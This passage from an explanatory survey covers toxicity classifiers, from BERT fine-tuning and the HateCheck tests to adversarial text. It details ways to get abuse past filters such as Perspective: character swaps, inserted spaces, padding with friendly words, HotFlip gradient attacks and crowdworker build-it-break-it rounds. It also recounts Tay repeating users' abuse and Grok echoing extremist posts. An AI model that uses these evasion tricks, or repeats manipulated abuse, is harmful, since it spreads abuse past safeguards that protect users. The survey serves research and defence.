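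The researchers then read 200 comments labelled toxic that the combined classifier had missed and 200 labelled harmless that it had flagged. They disagreed with the dataset's label in 23% of the misses and 53% of the false alarms. If the sample is typical, about 840 of the 1,581 false alarms were toxic comments that the raters had marked as harmless. The classifier was therefore probably better than its score suggested.

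They sorted the comments with sound labels by the likely cause of the error. A comment could have more than one.

| Error | Feature of the comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No common swear word or hateful word | 50% |
| Missed | Rare, misspelled or slang words | 30% |
| Missed | Rhetorical question | 21% |
| Missed | Metaphor or comparison | 16% |
| Missed | Sarcasm or irony | 11% |
| Wrongly flagged | Swear word | 60% |
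| Wrongly flagged | Quotation of or reference to toxic language | 17% |
| Wrongly flagged | Rare, misspelled or slang words | 8% |

The classifier missed "She looks like a horse" because none of the words is offensive alone. It also flagged an apology in which the author called himself an "asshole", and a note from someone who had deleted an antisemitic comment and quoted it. Spertus had found similar errors in 1997. Word vectors had made unfamiliar insults easier to recognise, but each word still had the same vector in an attack as in an apology.

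### How attention changes the meaning of a word

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network designed for translation. It uses attention to give each word a new vector that depends on the rest of the text. It first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then adds a vector for the token's position, because attention would otherwise ignore word order.

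The network then multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second token contributes to the first one's new vector. The value is what it contributes. For all tokens at once, the calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is how many numbers each key contains. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the dot products from growing so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, which would make the network hard to train.

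Take the phrase "That guinea pig". Suppose that keys have four numbers, so √dₖ is 2, and that values have two, the first for how strongly a word suggests an animal and the second for how strongly it suggests an insult. Real networks use many more numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning. This is how the network would calculate the new vector for "pig":

| Token | Dot product with the query of "pig" | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
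|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| guinea | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| pig | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives (1.58, 0.24), so "pig" now mostly suggests an animal. If "greedy" replaces "guinea", with the same key but a value of (0, 2), the result is (0.24, 1.58), and "pig" mostly suggests an insult. Before this step, "pig" had the same vector in both phrases.

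A transformer does this several times in parallel, using attention heads with different learned weights, and then repeats the process in further layers. One head might connect an adjective with its noun while another connects "not" with the word it negates. The distance between words matters much less than in earlier networks, because any two words can interact directly in a single layer. A recurrent network, for example, has to carry information about "never" through an update at every word before it reaches "idiot". However, every token in a transformer interacts with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of dot products.

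### BERT and fine-tuning

A transformer has too many weights to learn a language from a hundred thousand labelled comments. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *BERT* by first training the model on unlabelled text, which is called pre-training. They used 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

BERT was pre-trained mainly to fill in missing words. The training program chose 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict each one from the words on both sides. In "He apologised for calling her an ___", the words before the gap suggest an insult, and predicting one requires some knowledge of what people apologise for. Because the marker for a blank would never appear in BERT's later tasks, the program used it for only 80% of the chosen tokens, replaced 10% with a random token and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT was also trained to predict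 whether one passage followed another in the original text.

To turn BERT into a toxicity classifier, developers fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on labelled messages. A special token comes before the first word of every text, and its final vector serves as a summary of the whole text. In the smaller version of BERT, this vector has 768 numbers. A new linear layer uses them to compute one score for "toxic" and one for "harmless", each with its own set of weights, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities.

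The penalty for each training message is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. For a toxic message, the penalty is 1.61 if the classifier gave a 20% probability of it being toxic, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Training reduces the penalty by adjusting the 1,536 new weights and BERT's existing 110 million. The existing weights have to change too, because the summary vector isn't meaningful before fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for any task in their paper in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, so a small team could build a classifier without paying for pre-training.

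### The improvement on Wikipedia comments

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on the Kaggle comments, combining the six labels into one "offensive" class. The paper compared this model with fastText and with the published result for a bidirectional LSTM from *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018).

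| Classifier | F1 for offensive comments | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| LSTM of Khatri and colleagues | not reported | 95.4% |
| BERT | 83.4% | 96.7% |

BERT's lead over fastText is 12 points in the first column and only 1.9 in the second. Weighted F1 averages the scores of the two classes in proportion to their size, and about 90% of the comments were safe. The published figures imply an F1 for safe comments of about 97.4% for fastText and 98.2% for BERT:

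fastText: 0.9 × 97.4 + 0.1 × 71.4 = 94.8

BERT: 0.9 × 98.2 + 0.1 × 83.4 = 96.7

The 12-point improvement on offensive comments therefore adds 1.2 points to the weighted score. A classifier that flagged nothing would still have a weighted F1 of about 85%, so Dinan and colleagues preferred the F1 for offensive comments.

The comparison with the LSTM is not a fair test of the two designs. Khatri and colleagues' network scored 90.2% when trained on Wikipedia comments alone, and 95.4% when they added tweets and millions of Reddit comments. The lower score is below even fastText's in the other experiment, so differences in the test comments or the training settings may account for part of the gap. BERT's advantage over fastText also does not prove that attention alone made the difference, since BERT kept far more from its pre-training than a table of word vectors.

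Khatri and colleagues were building a filter for chatbots and found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia could perform poorly on chatbot conversations. They tested their classifiers on 5,929 utterances that Amazon had collected from the Alexa Prize, its competition for chatbots that can talk about any subject. Of these, 1,517 were "sensitive", a category that included insults, racism, sexual remarks and threats.

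| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of about 800 offensive words | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% |
| LSTM trained on Reddit comments | 90.1% | 92.0% |

The Wikipedia classifier was almost always right when it flagged something, but it missed 59% of the sensitive utterances. The median utterance was four words long, compared with 23 for a Wikipedia comment. Some utterances, such as "tell me something dirty", were also unlike anything Wikipedia's raters were looking for.

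To get more suitable training data, the researchers ranked over 5,000 Reddit communities by how often their members used words from the list. They took 10 million comments from the top communities, choosing those that contained a listed word or scored above 0.8 on the Wikipedia classifier. They took another 10 million from the bottom communities, choosing those that had no listed words and scored below 0.3. No one labelled the comments by hand. Recall more than doubled, but no version of the classifier caught "You've done so well for someone with your education level."

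### OffensEval

Competitions allowed broader comparisons because many teams worked on the same data. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes OffensEval, which used 14,100 English tweets. Its main task was to separate offensive tweets, including those with untargeted swearing, from the rest. The organisers ranked the teams by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes with equal weight.

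The winning team used BERT with its default settings and scored 0.829. Seven of the top ten teams also used BERT. The organisers' own convolutional network scored 0.800, their bidirectional LSTM 0.750 and their SVM 0.690. The best entry without BERT combined convolutional and recurrent networks and came sixth with 0.806. BERT's lead over a carefully built older system was therefore about 2 points, much smaller than its lead over fastText on Wikipedia comments.

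A set of keyword rules came first, ahead of BERT, in a second task, where teams had to decide whether an offensive tweet was aimed at someone or was just swearing. The rules scored 0.755, and the best BERT team from the main task scored 0.716. The team that used the rules had finished 76th in the main task. The test contained only 27 untargeted tweets, so a few different classifications could have changed the ranking.

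By the following year, transformers were dominant. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, report that all of the top ten English systems used BERT or one of its successors. The winner scored 0.920, and 58 other teams were within two points of it. The competition also covered Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish, for which many teams used versions of BERT trained on text in many languages.

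The 2020 test was probably easier, so the rise from 0.829 to 0.920 doesn't mean that classifiers had improved by 9 points. The organisers used four models, including BERT, to find tweets that were likely to be offensive, and then had people label them. They also added 2,500 tweets that the models classified as harmless, without further checks. This would leave out many of the tweets that are difficult for BERT. On a sample of the tweets flagged as offensive, the human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.988, where 1 is complete agreement.

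### HateBERT and HateCheck

The books and encyclopaedia articles used to pre-train BERT contain little of the slang that people use to abuse one another online. HateBERT is a version of BERT with additional pre-training on about 43 million tokens from Reddit communities that the site had banned. The model again learned by predicting missing words, so this step needed no labels. Caselli and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *HateBERT* and reported that, after fine-tuning, it did better than the original BERT on three datasets.

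Scores on datasets like these show little about which kinds of message a classifier gets wrong. To identify these errors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 29 functional tests based on earlier research and interviews. Each test is a group of short messages that check one ability and have the same correct label. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". A classifier that flags both has probably learned to react to the word "hate".

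Many of the harmless messages share words with hateful ones. Some quote hate speech in order to condemn it, like the note about the deleted comment that fooled van Aken and colleagues' classifier. Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on transformers that were close to the best available and on two commercial systems, and found "critical model weaknesses". A classifier can do well on ordinary test data and still fail one of these tests completely, because the kind of message it covers may be rare in that data.

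*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages. It left out the tests for slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Passing one of these tests shows that a classifier can handle a particular set of short, clear examples, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can handle the longer, messier messages people really send.

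*ToxCCIn* (2021) suggests why a transformer can still make crude mistakes. Its BERT-based classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.979 to the fragment "nt" in a misspelling of "magnificent". The researchers suspected that it had learned this from "ignorant" and "arrogant", which end in the same letters. In another sentence, the classifier treated "brown" as the most toxic word. Attention lets the surrounding words change what a token contributes, but a fine-tuned network can still learn to rely on tokens that are common in toxic examples.

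BERT remained in wide use long after larger language models appeared, and in their 2025 review, Shahi and Majchrzak still called it the state of the art for detecting toxic content. Many of the same kinds of cases also remained difficult. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) found that ChatGPT had difficulty with sarcasm, passive aggression and comments whose toxicity depended on context, and that 46 of its apparent errors came from wrong human labels. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of romance game players, reports that classifiers still missed toxic messages that used disguised spelling or community-specific expressions.

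## From 2016: Tay and altered text that fools toxicity filters

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay imitated the slang of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft wanted it to learn language from the people it talked to. Microsoft had first trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

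A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan and encouraged others to flood it with abuse. Many of them told Tay to "repeat after me", and it posted whatever they wrote next. They did not disguise the abuse, so a good classifier could have caught much of it before Tay posted it. Microsoft had prepared safe answers on a few sensitive subjects, but these covered very little of what people asked Tay to repeat.

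It is less clear how much Tay learned from its attackers. A 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database found that many of the worst tweets copied users, but that others were unprompted. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. If so, it was an early case of poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the conversations a bot learns from. But Tay could also have built the sentence from its original training data, so the reply is weak evidence of poisoning.

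Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. Several designers thought the company should have expected such an attack. Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had often been a target of online abuse, argued that designers should ask in advance how people could use a product to hurt someone. Caroline Sinders, quoted in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, called it "a design flaw" if users can teach a bot to be racist. Microsoft already had experience with XiaoIce, a similar bot it had released in China in 2014. According to an article from Santa Clara University, some journalists called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two, but years of friendly conversations are a poor test of how a bot will handle hostile ones.

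Tay's successor, Zo, refused to discuss politics, religion and some other subjects, and left the conversation if the user persisted. This made Zo harder to provoke but less useful to anyone who wanted to talk about their church.

### Toxic replies without an attack

Other chatbots have produced hateful replies for different reasons. Lee Luda, a South Korean bot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, opened to the public in December 2020. Its developer, Scatter Lab, built it from private messages that people had uploaded to the company's relationship-advice app. Some users tried to draw sexual remarks from Luda, but its replies also expressed disgust at lesbians when people simply asked for its opinion. Scatter Lab suspended it after about three weeks. The company apologised and said that filtering out the hateful terms it found during six months of testing had not been enough.

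In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the software around the language model. The update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. As a result, xAI said, Grok echoed extremist views in users' posts. Musk added that it had been too eager to please users. Some of those users may have provoked it on purpose, but by xAI's account the instructions had made Grok much easier to provoke.

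If these explanations are right, better protection against trolls would not have helped Luda much, and its developer needed cleaner data or a better filter on the chatbot's replies. A filter on replies could have helped in all three cases if it recognised the abuse. From 2017, researchers showed how easily people could keep a filter from recognising abuse by changing a few characters.

### Changing the text but not its meaning

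An altered message counts as an adversarial example if it scores below the threshold but still means the same to a reader. If s(x) is the score of the original message x, x′ is the altered version and t is the threshold, then:

s(x) > t and s(x′) ≤ t, while x and x′ have the same meaning

A program can check the two scores, but only people can really judge the meaning. Researchers who study images avoid this problem by limiting the size of the change. An image is a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, so they can require that:

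‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, and ε is a limit small enough that people hardly notice the difference. Text has no equivalent, because no letter is only slightly different from "d". Counting changed letters is a crude substitute. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while an insult can stay readable after several changes.

Finding a change that works is also harder with text. An attacker who knows an image classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's loss, or penalty for error, changes as each pixel changes. The attacker can then adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Letters can't be adjusted slightly, but Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found in *HotFlip* that an attacker can still use gradients to rank possible replacements.

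Their method works on networks that read text one character at a time. Such a network represents each character as a list with a 1 for the character that is there and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing "d" with "p" therefore lowers one number from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, which gives this estimate:

estimated rise in loss = gradient for the new character − gradient for the old character

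Suppose that, at one position, the gradient is −0.2 for "d", 0.9 for "p" and 0.1 for "t". Replacing "d" with "p" would raise the loss by an estimated 1.1, and replacing it with "t" by 0.3, so HotFlip ranks "p" first. One gradient calculation gives estimates for every character at every position. Testing every single-character replacement directly in a 200-character message, with an alphabet of 96 characters, would take 19,000 runs of the classifier.

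The estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a replacement is a large one. HotFlip therefore keeps several promising sequences of changes and recalculates the gradient after each step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts news stories into four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, the method fooled the network on more than 90% of the stories, even when they counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. The changes barely affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones.

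Replacing whole words was much less effective. A different word often changes the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad", so the researchers allowed only replacements with a similar word vector and the same part of speech. Under these restrictions, changing one or two words produced adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

Detecting abuse is a different task from classifying news topics or film reviews, and few people who write abusive messages know the filter's weights. But attacks developed against one classifier can also work on another. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) developed character changes against their own toxicity classifier. When they altered a set of toxic comments this way, 42% lost their "toxic" label on Perspective, although people still recognised such comments as toxic.

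### Nine phrases on Perspective

When Perspective was new, people could fool it without knowing its weights. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine phrases from the service's demonstration page, including "It's stupid and wrong", and altered the insulting words by hand. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) describes how they misspelled the words or inserted punctuation or spaces. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

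Spertus's classifier missed an insult with spaced-out letters in 1997, and twenty years later the same kind of change lowered the toxicity score of one of the nine phrases from 79% to 17%. A change that worked on a word in one phrase usually worked on it in others too, so attackers would not have to find a new change for every message.

Nine phrases are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and the researchers tried different changes until they found one that worked. They observed that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings. The experiment therefore shows what a persistent attacker could do, but it is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary typing errors.

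### Seven models and six kinds of change

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested altered text on a much larger scale in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). They rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers and applied six automatic changes to the hateful messages in the test data. Two altered spelling, two altered spacing, and two added unrelated words at the end.

The table gives two of the models' F1 scores for the hateful class. The character model is logistic regression on character n-grams, trained on the Wikipedia comments of Wulczyn and colleagues. The word model is an LSTM trained on the tweets that Badjatiya and colleagues used. "Retrained" means that the researchers had added copies of the training messages, altered with the same kind of change, to the training set.

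| Change to hateful messages | Character model | Retrained | Word model | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped within words | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added within words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
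| Words from harmless messages added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The word model replaces any word outside its fixed vocabulary with an "unknown" marker, so a misspelled insult disappears. If the spaces are removed, the whole message becomes a single unknown word. The character model loses much less, because many of the insult's n-grams remain intact.

Retraining repaired most of the damage but could not help the word model with missing spaces. Each training message without spaces becomes one new "word", which is useful only if someone later sends exactly the same message.

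Added words cause a different problem. Gröndahl and colleagues pointed out that a hateful message remains hateful however much harmless text follows it, but a classifier scores the text as a whole, so enough harmless words can outweigh the insult, much as they dilute it in fastText's average. The researchers suggested going back to methods that look only for signs of hate.

A detector that ignored all friendly words would probably produce more false positives for harmless sentences that contain swear words. Perspective already made this mistake. When the researchers added a swear word to "You are great", the sentence's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. They therefore also recommended trying methods that disregard swear words on their own.

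Removing the spaces and adding one friendly word reduced the F1 of all five word-based models to 0.01 or less. The F1 of the two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The researchers also retested Hosseini and colleagues' altered phrases on Perspective. The phrases scored between 0.38 and 0.94, much higher than in 2017, and the researchers concluded that Google had updated the service. But their own combination of removed spaces and a friendly word brought all nine phrases below 0.40, the level under which Perspective rated a comment as unlikely to be toxic.

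### Are character-level models safer?

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that using characters instead of words was the most effective protection against their attacks, but Ebrahimi and colleagues thought character-level models were especially fragile. In their network, changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's representation close to those of "moral" and "coral". A word-level model would at least have treated "loral" as unknown.

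The disagreement arises partly because the attackers differ. Gröndahl and colleagues altered words at random or by a fixed rule, without looking inside the classifier, while HotFlip uses the classifier's weights to find the most damaging letter to change. The models also differ. Logistic regression adds up evidence from many separate n-grams, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' network combines the letters of a word into one representation. A character-level model is therefore a sensible defence against people who disguise insults by guesswork, but it may offer little protection against someone who can calculate its gradients.

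The comparison in the table is not entirely fair to the word model either. Both character-based models were trained on Wikipedia comments, with a median length of 42 words, and the word-based ones on tweets, with a median of about 20. Adding 10 to 50 words changes a tweet far more than it changes a long comment. The network's design also mattered. On the same tweets with common words added, a word-based network with a convolutional layer kept an F1 of 0.64, compared with the LSTM's 0.27.

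### Spelling correction and training on altered text

Normalisation converts altered text back into ordinary spelling before the classifier processes it. A program can easily reverse a fixed rule, such as replacing certain letters with certain numbers, but misspellings that follow no rule are harder to correct. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, a spell-checker raised the LSTM's F1 on swapped letters from 0.40 to 0.67, but raised another word-based model's only from 0.23 to 0.43. Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell-checking may also cause more false positives. A spell-checker can turn an unusual name or a word from another language into an insult.

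For character-level models, developers can delete every space from both the training data and incoming messages, so that attacks that add or remove spaces have no effect. Deleting the spaces also removes word boundaries, but this lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

Adversarial training, or training on altered text, is a more general defense. Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to alter the training text as the classifier trained, and the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%. Training on random character changes reduced it only to 96%. The rate after HotFlip training was still high partly because the attack in the test searched more thoroughly than the version that was fast enough to use in training. The classifier trained with HotFlip also made slightly fewer errors on unaltered news stories, 7.7% instead of 8.3%.

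The main limit of training on altered text is the number of possible changes, and Hosseini and colleagues considered it impractical to train a classifier on every variant of every word. Such training can also make a classifier worse. When Gröndahl and colleagues trained the classifier of Davidson and colleagues on hateful tweets with harmless words added, its F1 on such tweets fell from 0.45 to 0.30. They attributed this to the small share of hate speech in the data, which probably led the model to associate the added words with the other classes.

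Some defences act on the sender rather than the text. Attackers usually need several attempts, so Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose messages the filter repeatedly flags. That might slow attackers down, but in a chatbot it could also lock out someone describing abuse they have suffered, if the filter keeps mistakenly flagging their messages.

### When "not" makes an insult harmless

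Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the nine phrases, as in "It's not stupid and wrong". The negated phrases still scored between 65% and 84% for toxicity. Researchers often call this a negation attack, but it causes false positives rather than letting abuse through, because the new sentences are mostly harmless.

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tried to correct this with a program that wraps an existing classifier. The program uses grammar to divide a message into parts that a "not" affects and parts it doesn't, and the classifier scores each part. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the program replaces its score s with 1 − s. It then averages the scores, weighting each part by its number of words.

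In "The weather is lovely and you are not an idiot", for example, the first seven words might score 0.05 and "not an idiot" 0.90. The program changes 0.90 to 0.10, so the total is:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.065

The researchers made 800 test sentences by inserting "not" before words that contributed most to the toxicity of comments. Perspective alone classed 0.3% as harmless. With the program described above, the share rose to 82% on one part of the test and 87% on the other. Replacing negated words with their opposites instead reached only about 40%, partly because many swear words have no opposite.

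These figures are weak evidence of how well the filter would work in a chatbot. Every test sentence counted as harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. Some sentences were probably still abusive, because the researchers negated only the words that most influenced the score and left other insults in place. The averaging could also make real abuse easier to hide. In the researchers' worked example, averaging by length reduced Perspective's score from 0.80 to 0.20 without reversing any scores, and it could do the same for a real insult. The paper's newest references date from 2022, so its tests of Perspective may also be several years old.

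### Updating a classifier as the disguises change

Classifiers based on BERT split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so they don't lose an altered insult completely, but the pieces may have little to do with the original word. Kang, Miao and colleagues measured the effect in *ContiGuard* (2026), using comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection altered in nine ways. Seven changed the words, for example by inserting symbols, repeating letters or abbreviating. The other two surrounded the comment with distracting or authoritative-sounding text.

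The average accuracy of nine existing detectors was between 14.4% and 35.8% lower, in relative terms, on altered text than on ordinary text. Perspective's fell by 25.9%, from about 87% to 65%. The detector with the smallest drop was less accurate than Perspective on both ordinary and altered text.

| Kind of change | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | ContiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | 77.2% | 66.2% | 85.6% |
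| Letters repeated | 64.6% | 52.2% | 87.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 64.8% | 50.8% | 90.4% |
| Abbreviations and slang | 50.9% | 51.0% | 80.6% |
| Distracting text added | 64.4% | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all nine kinds | 64.7% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

An accuracy of about 50% on this test appears to be no better than guessing. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one kind of change, it did well on that kind, but its accuracy was close to chance on many of the others.

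ContiGuard trains a BERT classifier to recognize new disguises one after another. A large language model first suggests what the altered message might mean and lists signs of toxicity, and the classifier combines this with the message. During training, the system strengthens features that distinguish toxic from harmless text and weakens those that don't. It also stores some old examples and retrains on them, because a network that learns a new disguise tends to forget earlier ones.

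After learning all nine kinds, ContiGuard had an average accuracy of 86.5%, only 3% below its result on ordinary text. The table overstates its advantage over existing detectors, however, because only ContiGuard had trained on every kind of change in the test. Kang and colleagues also trained an ordinary detector, which reached 85.9% when it learned all nine kinds at once and 78.3% when it learned them in sequence without protection against forgetting. ContiGuard's main advantage is therefore that developers can train it on a new disguise without retraining on everything they have collected.

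The classifier still can't learn a disguise until developers have labelled examples of it, so attackers have an advantage until someone notices the new trick and collects enough messages. Consulting a language model about every message also takes time and money. In one experiment without the language model's suggestions, final accuracy fell to 82.0%. A version that used the language model only in training could check about 220 messages a second and performed well on NoisyHate, a collection of altered messages written by real people.

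The full system was more accurate on NoisyHate than on the artificial test, and it did better on NoisyHate when it had trained on only 20% to 60% of the artificial data. Kang and colleagues think this is because real users disguise their words less heavily than the program did. Tests that use automatically altered text may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary users get past a filter. They also don't cover people who, instead of disguising their words, look for an insult in ordinary language that the classifier doesn't recognise.

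## 2019: people are asked to beat a dialogue classifier

People can also get an insult past a classifier by wording it in ordinary language. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on the messages it had missed, then asked people to try again. They took the idea from "Build it, break it, fix it", a way of testing software in which some people write a program and others look for security holes in it.

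The researchers called a message offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a new acquaintance on the internet. They left the rest to the workers' judgment because they did not want to impose their own idea of what is unacceptable. The definition covers much more than hate speech, including, for example, a crude sexual remark that insults nobody.

Each worker could score up to five points. For each point, the worker had two attempts to write a message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They saw the classifier's result after each attempt. The points were worth no money. Half the time, the researchers suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied.

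In the first round, workers tried to beat the version of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments. The researchers collected 1,000 messages that fooled it and used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They collected another 1,000 in each of the second and third rounds, when a message had to get past both the original classifier and the most recently retrained one.

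Retraining on 3,000 new messages might help no matter how people wrote them, so as a control, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from people who had no classifier to beat and trained separate classifiers on those. They added nine safe messages to each collection for every offensive one. The safe messages came from ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other, and two workers had checked each message.

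### What people wrote to get past the classifier

| | No classifier to beat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | – | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% |

Workers easily beat the original classifier, even though it had done well on Wikipedia comments. Their scores then fell, partly because they had to fool two classifiers at once from the second round on, and partly because the retrained classifiers had improved. In the third round, the latest classifier flagged about 81% of the messages that workers tried, while the original flagged only 17% of them.

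Workers quickly gave up swearing. The researchers also had people label 100 messages from the first round and 100 from the control, without knowing which were which. Negation appeared in 23% of the first-round messages and 12% of the control messages. Figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", appeared in 19% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. More of the first-round messages also required knowledge of the world, for example that many cultures find eating cats offensive. The kind of abuse differed more, with bullying making up 60% of the control messages but only 28% of those from the first round.

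### What retraining gained and what it cost

The table gives F1 for offensive messages. The "standard" classifier trained on all the control messages, and the "adversarial" classifier on all three rounds of messages that had fooled a classifier. Both also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Test messages | Original | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
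| Control messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's recall and F1 on these offensive messages had to be zero, because the researchers kept an offensive message only if that classifier had marked it as safe. These scores don't measure how it would do on other messages.

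Across the three adversarial rounds, the adversarial classifier caught 195 of the 300 offensive messages, and the standard classifier caught 86. However, the adversarial classifier had an advantage because it had trained on other messages from the same rounds. A fairer comparison uses the classifier that had trained on only the first adversarial round. On messages from the third round, which it had never seen and which nobody had written to fool it, its F1 was 32.1. The standard classifier scored 13.7, despite training on three times as many new messages. Training on messages that fool a classifier seems to improve it in ways that training on ordinary offensive messages doesn't.

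They also made the classifier flag harmless comments too often. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 toxic comments in the test data, the adversarial classifier caught about 45 more than the original and flagged about 205 more harmless ones. The standard classifier's precision fell only to 82.2%.

The likely reason is that workers wrote offensive messages that seemed harmless, but nobody wrote harmless messages that seemed offensive, so the classifier mostly learned new grounds for flagging a message. Some of the change may also come from an adjustment the researchers made after training. They changed a constant in the classifier's last layer to get the best F1 on the new messages, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

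### Replies that depend on the conversation

For a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply that would get past both the original classifier and the adversarial one. Both classifiers took only the reply as input. In one example, a person who regrets missing a chance at a basketball career learns that the other speaker works at a gas station and answers, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station", which would be a harmless remark about ambition outside the conversation.

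The average score rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89, and the messages became shorter, because part of the insult was already in the conversation. The real increase may have been larger. Workers got 76.8% of their individual messages past both classifiers, compared with 18.3% in the third round. With two attempts per point, that rate should produce an average score of about 4.7. The same calculation closely matches the reported scores for the first three rounds, so it is unclear why it fails here.

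The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies and trained new classifiers on them, with and without the preceding conversation. They also tried marking which part of the text was the reply. Besides the vectors for a token and its position, BERT can add a third for the token's segment, or part of the text. It had learned to use two segments during pre-training on pairs of passages. The researchers made the preceding conversation one segment and the reply the other.

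For example, suppose the vector for "station" is (0.4, 0.1), the vector for the conversation segment is (0.5, 0) and the vector for the reply segment is (0, 0.5). If we ignore position and add the word and segment vectors, "station" becomes (0.9, 0.1) in "i work at a gas station" and (0.4, 0.6) in the reply. The network can then distinguish a word in the message it is classifying from the same word earlier in the conversation.

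| Classifier | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, no segment markers | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT with segment markers | 59.0 | 66.4 |

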